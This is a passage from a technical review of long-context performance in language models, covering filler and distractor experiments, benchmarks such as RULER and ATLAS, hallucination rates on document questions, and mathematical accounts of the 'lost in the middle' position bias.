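Claude's results for sums and programming are identical at every length, including the starting score of 90.2%, which suggests a copying error. The numbers fit the programming test, where 90.2% is 148 of the 164 exercises, while all the other scores for sums in the study are whole percentages. Claude's real results for sums are therefore probably missing. The model also appears as Claude 3.5 in the study's table but as Claude 3.7 in its text.

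Claude's accuracy on the exam questions fell 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most likely it often failed to pick an option at all, perhaps because it replied that the question was incomplete. Not answering is still a failure, but a different one from reasoning badly.

Excluding that result, no closed model lost more than 7 points at 30,000 tokens. Gemini's programming score fell by 11 points with 7,500 spaces and then mostly recovered, and its maths score rose at every length. The researchers didn't run the recitation test on the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite from a long input, so the evidence for the claim about perfect retrieval comes from two small open models.

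### Filler that competes with the evidence

Liu (2026) argued that length itself does not make models less reliable. In Liu's lookup task, a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" was placed at a random depth in the input, which ended by asking for the river's code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was more sentences of the same form, giving codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. Since the list included "river", some of these sentences gave the river a different code. Liu also masked the neutral filler, as Du and colleagues had done.

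Liu measured the loss as the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the correct code became than in the short prompt. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32,000 tokens, the loss was 0.004 with random numbers as filler, which is practically zero. With the same numbers masked, it was 1.20, which means the correct code was about 3.3 times less likely. With competing sentences, it was 4.76, or more than 100 times less likely. Accuracy at that length was 0.96 to 0.99 with the three neutral fillers visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with them masked. Masking the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points. With competing sentences, accuracy was between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

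But nothing in the competing prompts seems to mark the original sentence as the true one, so when another sentence gives the river a different code, even a perfect reader can only guess. Prompts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these contradictions on average. A reader that gave all 51 codes an equal chance would lose the natural logarithm of 51, about 3.9, which is most of the 4.76 that the model lost. The model also has a weakness of its own, since at 2,048 tokens it lost 1.37 with a single contradiction, twice the 0.69 that it would lose by guessing evenly between two codes. At long lengths, though, the experiment mostly shows the effect of asking a question that has no clear answer.

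Sentences that resembled the evidence without contradicting it did little harm to accuracy. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when no other code was given for the river, compared with 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one was. Liu couldn't test the effect of similar but non-contradictory sentences at greater lengths because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

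Liu's other main result is that attention to the evidence predicted the loss much better than length did. In each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, then measured what share of that attention the evidence kept in longer prompts. Over 126,473 trials with 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply, which would explain why the model could tolerate so much neutral text.

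This comparison is somewhat biased against length, which varied only by a factor of four, while the content varied from meaningless numbers to direct contradictions. Among prompts without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance. But attention still explained more of the variance than length did on longer prompts. For the two models that Liu tested between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance and length explained 2 to 3%.

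Other researchers have found that competing passages also reduce accuracy on questions that have a clear answer. *The First Drop of Ink* kept the prompt at 128,000 tokens and varied the proportion of passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance had occurred by the time these passages made up a tenth of the filler. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) replaced the passages that a search program ranked highest with lower-ranked ones, keeping the length and number of passages nearly the same, and models then correctly answered some of the questions they had missed. With GPT-5-mini, *MUDDLE* (2026) found that related documents reduced accuracy more than random documents of the same length, which did almost no harm. The effect was small, and the paper treats it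 as only a hint about the direction.

Even so, competition may not be the only cause. *The First Drop of Ink* also reports that filtering out misleading passages helped mostly by shortening the prompt. Apart from that effect, removing them helped a lot only when almost none were left.

### Does length alone harm reasoning?

Liu repeated the masking experiment of Du and colleagues on 1,000 MMLU questions with two other models, and both lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. The loss is real, but it doesn't show how much length itself hurts, because on the lookup task masked filler did far more damage than the same filler left visible. Liu attributes this difference to long gaps in the positions, which don't occur in training. The evidence is just as far from the question when the filler is visible, so distance alone can't explain the difference, and the damage seems to come from a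 long distance with no visible text in between.

Spaces are also a poor stand-in for length. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with 4,096 tokens of different fillers:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Du and colleagues chose spaces because they expected them to distract the least, but here spaces lowered the score by 23 points and neutral text lowered it by less than 2. The drop from spaces didn't appear at 2,048 tokens. The model may handle thousands of spaces in a row badly because they are rare in ordinary text.

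These experiments can't add length without adding content, so if accuracy falls with one kind of filler, the cause may be that filler and not the length. If accuracy stays the same with even one kind of visible filler, then length alone isn't enough to lower it, at least in that model and on that task. Liu found such fillers for Qwen2.5-1.5B on fact lookup, at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. Three other small models also stayed accurate with neutral text up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B's accuracy had already fallen to 0.91 at 2,048.

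The evidence on reasoning is mixed. When Du and colleagues added 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama's score on the exam questions fell by 21 points. The essays were ordinary visible text, so Liu's objections to masking and spaces don't explain the drop. Levy and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length even when both key paragraphs stood together at the end of the prompt. Both studies used models that are now old, but *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that four newer models scored 9 to 15% lower on olympiad-level maths, and reasoned much more briefly, when the context held other material.

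The best evidence that length alone does little harm comes from Zhang and colleagues, who placed maths problems in the middle and at the end of prompts. When the problem came at the end, after worked solutions to other problems, all nine models scored between 86% and 100% at lengths from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Filler made of other maths problems changed accuracy at the end by at most 6 points. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which failed almost completely when the problem was in the middle, scored 94% at 64,000 tokens when it was at the end. But these small samples could hide a loss of several points, and the worked solutions may have helped the models by serving as examples.

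On balance, Du and colleagues have shown that small models can fail to use text they can recite, but not that length alone is the reason. Liu has shown that a small model can look up a fact in a long text with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as nothing in the text contradicts the fact. This is only weak evidence about reasoning, because it comes from one artificial task and, apart from the masked MMLU test, from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

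An experiment to test whether length alone harms reasoning would put the evidence and the question together at the end of the prompt, so that the model has little need to search for the evidence or connect it to a distant question. Before them would come visible text of several kinds, such as unrelated prose, the same prose with its sentences shuffled, and random words, at lengths from zero to at least 30,000 tokens. Du and colleagues used this layout only with spaces, and Liu tested neutral text on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens. With 1,000 questions, each score would be accurate to within about three points. If accuracy held steady with any of these texts, length alone would not explain the harm in that model. If it fell by about the same amount with all of them, length would be the most likely cause. The test would need to include large current models, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0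 lost so little accuracy with 30,000 spaces that their results may differ from those of Llama-3.1-8B.

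## Tests on long documents and collections

People often give language models a stack of contracts or a whole code repository and ask questions whose answers may depend on facts in many places. Tests on long documents and collections imitate this. For example, a model might have to count how many of 20 leases allow pets, which requires finding the relevant clause in each lease.

Longer collections are also harder in other ways. A set of 200 leases has ten times as many clauses to count as a set of 20, and many more competing statements. Sorting existing questions by document length doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer documents come with different questions. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that can only choose from a constrained set of outputs, on a collection of tasks called LongBench. Jev's accuracy was 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and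 74.5% on texts of around 20,000. Two recent chat models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. Length may have caused these drops, or the questions about longer texts may have been harder.

### RULER and effective context length

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is designed to measure how much of its advertised context window a model can use. The texts are artificial, but the 13 tasks go beyond finding one needle. Some require the model to find several needles. Others require it to follow a chain of variables scattered through the text (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) or name the most frequent words in a long list.

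The tests covered 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length. The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective context length was the longest input at which its average score beat that mark. Developers claimed that all 17 models could handle at least 32,000 tokens, and ten passed at that length. The table gives the percentage scores for five of the models.

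| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| GradientAI Llama-3-70B | 1M | 16K | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 |
| LWM-7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

Some models failed in ways that a needle test would miss. In one of the word-counting tasks, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output at 128,000 tokens was copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. Mistral-7B sometimes listed common English words such as "the" and "an" without counting anything.

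The effective length depends heavily on the pass mark. GradientAI's model has an effective length of 16,000 tokens because it missed the mark at 32,000 by 0.2 points. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, LWM-7B lost 17 points and Qwen2-72B lost 43. LWM-7B still has the shorter effective length because it never reached the mark. The measure therefore reflects how good a model is as well as how much its score drops on longer inputs.

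Hsieh and colleagues recommended RULER as a convenient check but preferred more realistic tests where they exist. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

### Missed facts and invented answers

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) describes a much larger test, which used 172 billion tokens. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Because the facts were already in the database, a program could score every reply without a human or another model as judge.

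Some questions were about a single document. Others required the model to combine information from several documents, for instance by counting or adding. The rest had no answer, because they asked about something that was not in the collection or about a detail that a document left out. If a model answered one of these unanswerable questions with a specific fact, it had made that fact up.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 32,000 tokens of documents. Of these, 26 were also tested at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. The published scores are for the best temperature at each length, so they slightly overstate the models' performance.

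The accuracy of the 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points and a mean of 12.4 between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, and it got fewer than 30% of the questions right at either length. The 11 models also tested at 200,000 tokens scored an average of 23.9 points lower there than at 32,000. The table gives overall accuracy and the percentage of unanswerable questions for which the model invented an answer.

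| Model | Correct, 32K | 128K | 200K | Invented, 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 | 87.4 | – | 1.2 | 3.2 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | – | 26.5 | 30.6 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | – | 41.7 | 53.9 | – |
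| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 32.8 | 21.1 | – | 78.3 | 85.8 | – |

By 128,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers had risen for 19 of the 26 models and fallen for seven, with a median rise of about four percentage points. Roig's summary describes the rate as nearly tripling, which is true of the lowest rate, GLM 4.5's, but is larger than the typical change. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models invented answers to more than 10% of the unanswerable questions, and GLM 4.6 did so for more than two thirds.

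The results at 128,000 tokens don't fit well with Roig's further claim that invented answers cause much of the drop in accuracy. The published averages imply that unanswerable questions make up about a third of the overall score. Llama 3.1 405B invented answers about four points more often at 128,000 tokens, which explains only 1.4 of the 26 points it lost. It lost the rest on answerable questions. The claim fits better for GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens, where invented answers account for roughly 21 of the 56 points lost.

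Scores fell most on questions that combine documents. As length increased from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about one document and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions about several. Some of that difference comes from harder questions, because a longer collection usually gives the model more to combine. The unanswerable questions allow a fairer comparison because the correct reply is the same at every length, although a longer collection still contains more similar facts that a model could mistake for the missing one.

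Long inputs also made some models repeat themselves until they hit the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 2% of its replies at temperature one and in 14% at temperature zero, the setting people often choose to make a model more dependable.

The study has two main limits. Its documents come from templates, so they are probably more alike than real ones, and it includes no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

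### Eight abilities up to a million tokens

Those models do appear in *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that goes up to a million tokens. It measures eight abilities in 26 models by combining existing tests, several of which the researchers had to extend to new lengths.

| Ability | Task |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The eight-needle version of MRCR |
| Aggregation | Combining scattered facts, from a test called Oolong |
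| Reasoning | Following links in a network written out as a list |
| Question answering | Picking out the passages relevant to a question |
| Learning from examples | Classifying a text after reading many labelled ones |
| Code | Answering questions about a repository and fixing its code |
| Memory | Recalling details from a pre-written conversation |
| Overall assessment | Mixed questions on long documents |

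For the first seven abilities, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy at up to eight lengths between 8,000 and a million tokens. They averaged each ability's scores twice, once up to 128,000 tokens and once up to a million, giving more weight to the longer stretches. A score "at 1M" in ATLAS is therefore an average over all the lengths, with about half the weight on the stretch between 512,000 and a million tokens. The overall assessment uses each document's original length, so its score is the same in both averages. It makes up a third of the combined score, which therefore falls less than the scores that vary with length.

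Extending the range to a million tokens lowered the combined score by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning had the largest, at 60.5%.

The decline also varied by ability within a single model. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 and its question-answering score from 74.9 to 30.5, but it still scored 98.0 on learning from examples. Overall, retrieval and question answering declined the most, while code scores fell comparatively little in most models.

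Some of these losses come from missing text, because the test software cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's context window. A list of labelled examples still has plenty left after the cut, but a collection of passages can lose the only useful one. This may help explain why GLM-5 lost 80.6% of its score on question answering and nothing on learning from examples.

Huang and colleagues also compared models that write reasoning tokens with models that don't. Of the 15 reasoning models, 11 lost less than 25% of their combined score. The losses of the 11 other models ranged from 19.8% to 60.5%. But all the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in the reasoning group, so the comparison is partly between stronger and weaker models, and Huang and colleagues present it only as a correlation. Three models took the test both with and without reasoning, which makes for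 a better comparison:

| Model | Reasoning | Score up to 128K | Score up to 1M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | on | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | 63.1 | 50.6 | 20% |
| GLM-5 | on | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | off | 49.5 | 37.3 | 25% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | on | 64.3 | 47.1 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | off | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32% |

All three scored higher with reasoning over both ranges, but two also lost a larger share of their score. So reasoning seems to raise accuracy on long inputs without reliably slowing the decline.

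### The leaders at a million tokens

The best models in ATLAS kept most of their accuracy. The next table leaves out the overall assessment because it doesn't change with length. The basic abilities are retrieval, aggregation and reasoning, and the applied ones are question answering, learning from examples, code and memory.

| Model | Basic, up to 128K | Basic, up to 1M | Applied, up to 128K | Applied, up to 1M |
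|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |

These models kept between 77% and 89% of their scores. Their accuracy at exactly a million tokens is probably lower than the averages in the table, because those averages include shorter inputs.

The evidence on models released since ATLAS appeared in May 2026 is narrower. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on MRCR between 512,000 and a million tokens, which suggests that retrieval, one of the abilities that declined most in ATLAS, has become much more robust. This score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2's 47.3, which is an average over all lengths, but the gap is very large. The score covers none of the other abilities in ATLAS.

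On natural documents, accuracy seems to decline gradually with length. *WildTrace* (2026) reports that most systems did best on the shortest documents, and that the top systems lost accuracy slowly as the documents grew. Several systems did better in one length group than in the next shorter one, presumably because the groups' questions also differed in difficulty.

### Why one usable length misleads

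The context length a model can use depends on the task. Extending the range of ATLAS to a million tokens reduced GPT-5.2's question-answering score by more than half but left its score for learning from examples close to 100. A model's ranking can also depend on the task. Up to 128,000 tokens, Kimi-K2.6 ranked 18th of the 26 models in ATLAS on the basic abilities and sixth on the applied ones.

Good results at one length also don't guarantee good results at a longer one. Of the models in Roig's test that lost accuracy at 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 lost the least, but it lost another 26 points by 200,000 tokens.

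A harder task can make a model fail even when the length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in several ways. Models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did quite well on several of the basic versions, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder.

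In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what makes questions on real documents difficult. They gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 6,550 questions from 17 sources, with texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they measured what share of the text was evidence, how widely the evidence was scattered, and how many steps had to be done in sequence to reach the answer. For example, finding which of two films came out first takes two steps. Looking up the two dates counts as one step because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing the dates is the second.

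They then estimated how much lower the models scored when each property was high for its source (75th percentile) instead of low (25th), with the others held constant. The difference was 2.1 points for the amount of evidence, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for the number of steps and 1.1 for scatter. The drop from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens could be larger than 1.7 points, since the texts within one source may be similar in length.

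Greater length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely scattered and by 1.1 points when it was close together. Qin and colleagues call the decline with scattered evidence sharp, which seems too strong for a difference of 0.9 points. The questions with scattered evidence may also have been harder in ways the three measures don't capture. Qin and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the text around the evidence while keeping the evidence and the question the same, as the experiments with added filler do.

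## Mathematical explanations of position bias

Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that the transformer architecture alone produces the U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found. They simplify the transformer enough to calculate how much each input token contributes to the last token's final vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. They call this contribution the input token's influence.

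### Four tokens and two layers

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, starts with a network that nobody has trained. Its weights are random, so in a wide network all attention scores are close to zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal shares. Because of the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, the second splits its attention between two tokens, and token *i* takes a plain average of tokens 1 to *i*. The table of these weights, with one row per token, is known as the Cesàro matrix. For four tokens it is

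$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the last token's output is an equal average of all four tokens, so there is no position bias yet. The second layer averages the outputs of the first. Token 1 makes up all of the first output, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its weight in the last token is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.521. Token 4 makes up a quarter of the fourth output and none of the others, so its weight is 1/16. Multiplying *C* by itself gives the same numbers, and each further layer multiplies by *C* again and shifts more weight to the start.

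A residual connection lets each token keep some of its own vector. Suppose every layer mixes half of the old vector with half of the average. One layer then multiplies the vectors by (*I* + *C*)/2, where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and two layers multiply them by (*I* + 2*C* + *C*²)/4. The *I* term in this sum represents the path that skips attention in both layers, and in the last row it adds weight only to token 4.

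| Influence on the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Two layers, half residual | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

The last row is U-shaped even without training. Chowdhury leaves out the feed-forward and normalisation steps because they treat each token separately and can't move information between positions. Rotary encoding can also be left out, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change how their scores are distributed.

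### Depth and the strength of the residual connection

For long inputs, Chowdhury replaces the position of a token by *x*, the fraction of the way through the context. With *H* layers of attention and no residual connections, the influence at *x* is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where a value of 1 means as much influence as an even spread would give. One layer gives 1 everywhere. With 24 layers, the value halfway through the context is about 10⁻²⁶, and practically all influence is on the first token.

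With residual connections, the result depends heavily on how much attention each layer mixes in. If attention's share is α in each of *H* layers, the last token has at least (1 − α)^*H* of the total influence. With 24 layers and α = 1/2, that minimum is about one part in 17 million, which is still some 85 times the influence of the neighbouring token in an input of 2,048 tokens. With α = 0.05, the last token has 29% of the influence, and a token halfway through has 0.55 times what it would have if influence were spread evenly. Chowdhury's description of the middle as a "dead zone", where influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth, therefore fits attention without residual connections much better than it fits a network where each layer changes little.

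Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, by measuring how much the output changed after a tiny change to each of 2,048 input tokens. The predicted and measured rankings of positions by influence were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.99), and removing rotary encoding made almost no difference. The most influential position had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential one. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers showed a similar curve of influence by position.

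The shape of this U is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results. In the four-token example, token 3, the second to last, has the lowest weight. The second-to-last token has the lowest weight at any length, because uniform attention favours earlier tokens and the residual connection raises the weight of only the last one. Liu and colleagues' prompts ended with the question, so no passage contained the last token. On this theory, GPT-3.5-Turbo should have done worst when the answer was in the twentieth passage, but it did about nine points better there than when the answer was in the tenth.

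Something else must therefore widen the right side of the U. In the trained Qwen2, Chowdhury found that the influence of the last token had spread over the final 10 to 15% of the input. Training had also added sharp spikes, which appeared at the boundaries between excerpts when the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents.

### Mixing that varies from layer to layer

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from trained models instead. They write each layer as

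$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

where *A_t* holds the attention weights of layer *t*, which no longer have to be uniform, and λ_t is the weight of attention against the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the influence of each input token. Chowdhury's model is the special case with uniform attention and the same λ in every layer.

They prove three results about how a model's design affects the influence of early and late tokens. Adding a layer never reduces the total influence of the first *k* tokens, for any *k*, because the causal mask pulls influence towards the start. Lowering λ in any layer, which strengthens the residual connection, moves influence towards the end. A position encoding that favours recent tokens, such as ALiBi, also moves influence towards the end. Because ALiBi's penalty grows gradually with distance, it can increase the influence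 of the last few hundred tokens, not only the last one. The proof for position encoding doesn't cover rotary encoding.

All three results assume that later tokens, on the whole, direct their attention further to the right than earlier tokens do. Attention in real models nearly satisfies this assumption when averaged over many texts. For the models with rotary encoding, about 0.42% of the comparisons violated it, by tiny amounts. But the three pulls don't guarantee a U-shaped pattern of influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case that meets the assumption, yet the middle token has 84% of the influence because the last token directs 98% of its attention to the middle one.

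In 2025, Xinyi Wu and colleagues proved that in a causal transformer with only attention, all influence ends up on the first token as the number of layers grows without limit. Trained models with dozens of layers show no such collapse, which left the effect of great depth an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that residual connections alone don't prevent the collapse. Whether it happens depends on whether the λ values of all layers add up to a finite number.

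If λ is 1/2 in every layer, the sum is infinite and the influence still collapses, but more slowly. It collapses even if λ shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because that sum is also infinite. But if λ shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the last token keeps at least half of the total influence at any depth. The proof requires the query and key weights to stay bounded, so that every visible token gets some minimum amount of attention. The proof concerns infinitely many layers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that the λ values of real models would have a finite sum if the models could be extended that far.

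Their test on real models is the best evidence for the architectural account. They took ten trained models, from SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters to BLOOM with 176 billion, and measured each layer's λ from the sizes of the vectors. For the five ALiBi models, they removed the content of the text from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. They compared predicted and measured influence on 256-token texts from three collections, for a total of 30 comparisons. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the context. It was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2 and 0.09 with the measured λ.

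On texts of 2,048 tokens, the errors with measured λ were between 0.04 and 0.16. For two of the smaller ALiBi models, measuring λ was hardly better than fixing it at 1/2 (an error of 0.14 against 0.15 for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM). The predictions for the rotary models also rely more on what the models had learned. Zeroing the content would have removed the rotary signal too, so those predictions use average contributions from real text, and their success is weaker evidence about the architecture alone. Chowdhury makes the broader objection that the theory can't separate the architecture from what training did with it, because λ itself comes from trained models.

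Herasimchyk and colleagues also altered six of the models, multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2. They predicted beforehand that weakening attention would shift influence from the first tokens to the last, and that strengthening it would do the opposite. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were small enough to be chance. In the smaller BLOOM, weakening attention reduced the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a prediction of 1.21. The balance between attention and the residual connection therefore affects how influence is distributed in a trained model, though by less than the theory predicts.

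### Tokens as points on a circle

A third group used methods from the physics of gases. In *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026) treat each token as a point on a circle and depth as time. Each point moves under the pull of the points before it, and an ALiBi-like factor weakens the pull with distance in the sequence. The points start at random, independent positions. The researchers measure retrieval by how well the last point's final position reveals where a particular earlier point started.

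For an infinitely long context, the answer doesn't depend on where that earlier token stood. The usual analysis of such systems, which follows only the overall distribution of the points, therefore can't show position bias. The bias appears in the next correction, which is proportional to 1/*N* for *N* tokens. Duerinckx and colleagues solve the equation for this correction exactly and prove that it is U-shaped, growing without limit towards the start, rising again just before the end and having a single lowest point in between.

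The theorem holds only while the pull of the other points has acted for a short time, which corresponds to a shallow network or one whose layers change little. The advantage of the end comes from the distance penalty, not the residual connection, so it covers a range of recent tokens. The theory does not cover rotary encoding, and Duerinckx and colleagues checked it only with simulations, the most realistic of which had 48 tokens and random weight matrices. They did not test a trained model.

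Their measure, which they call accuracy, is very different from what Liu and colleagues measured. In the model on the circle, no question tells the last token which earlier token to recover. Accuracy is therefore close to chance at every position in a long context, with only a small U-shaped variation. A chatbot that answers questions about a document has learned to search for what the question asks, which the model on the circle can't do.

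### Dilution and the best of many rivals

Other proofs start from the attention scores and ask how far ahead the evidence has to be. Suppose that *m* other tokens each trail the evidence by no more than Δ. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), the share of attention on the evidence is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

To keep half of the attention, the evidence needs a score lead, Δ, of at least ln *m* over *m* other tokens, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. If Δ stays fixed while the number of tokens grows tenfold, the odds (the evidence's weight divided by that of everything else) fall by up to a factor of ten. The drop is largest when all the added tokens score as close to the evidence as Δ allows, but real filler can score far lower.

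In the same analysis, reasoning tokens can noticeably reduce the loss only if at least one of them first puts a fair amount of attention on the evidence, because they can pass on to later tokens only the information they have already picked up.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* asks about the strongest rival instead of the total. It treats the rivals' scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it assumes that the evidence's score can't exceed a fixed value γ. The more draws there are, the higher the best of them tends to be. For large *N*, the best of *N* draws is close to

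$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

and γ has to grow in the same way if accuracy is to stay high. For a thousand rivals this is 3.7 standard deviations, for 32,000 it is 4.6, and for a million it is 5.3. The table gives the resulting upper limits on accuracy if the model always fails when the evidence gets less than half of the attention.

| Score of the evidence | 1,000 rivals | 32,000 rivals | 1,000,000 rivals |
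|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 97% | 36% | 0% |
| 5 standard deviations | over 99.9% | 99% | 75% |
| 6 standard deviations | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With a separation of four standard deviations, the limit falls sharply as the number of rivals grows from a thousand to a million. Increasing the separation to six standard deviations removes nearly all of this loss, because the separation needed grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rivals. On this theory, a model that separates evidence from rivals only a little better than its predecessor could handle a far longer context. Consistent with this, scores on MRCR, which requires models to tell near-copies apart, have risen very fast, although training on similar tasks could also explain the rise.

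The limits also understate the problem, because they cover only failures in which a single rival scores higher than the evidence. If the standard deviation is 1, the evidence needs a score of about 4.6 to beat the strongest of 32,000 rivals, but about 10.9 to keep half of the attention against their combined weight. The strongest rival becomes the main danger when the scores are spread widely enough for one rival to outweigh all the others together.

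*N* counts only the competing items whose scores could realistically come near the evidence's, so it can be much smaller than the length of the context. For example, 32,000 random digits may contain almost no such items. The bound is therefore consistent with the experiments in which competing statements did more harm than neutral text, but it can't be used to predict the accuracy for a given document without first counting the competing items in it. Searching the document and giving the model only the best *K* passages reduces *N*, but this helps only if the search keeps the evidence.

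The theorem also describes a single step that has to select one item, whereas real models have many heads and layers. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't explain every long-context failure.

### From influence to accuracy

Chowdhury argues that the U-shaped curve present at initialisation survives training, because the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions in Qwen2-0.5B rose from 100 before training to about 1,000 after it. A separate run of 100 training steps on 50 documents also didn't flatten the curve, but that is a tiny fraction of normal training. Chowdhury adds that the bias can be overcome and that influence doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy.

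Influence and accuracy are very different measures. Chowdhury measured influence in trained models on ordinary documents, as did Herasimchyk and colleagues. Predicting the next word in such documents doesn't require the model to answer a question about a fact in the middle. The last few words usually matter most, so low influence in the middle may simply reflect good prediction. A question can change which tokens matter. A trained network can respond to that question, unlike an untrained one, whose attention doesn't depend on content. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and failed retrieval to future work.

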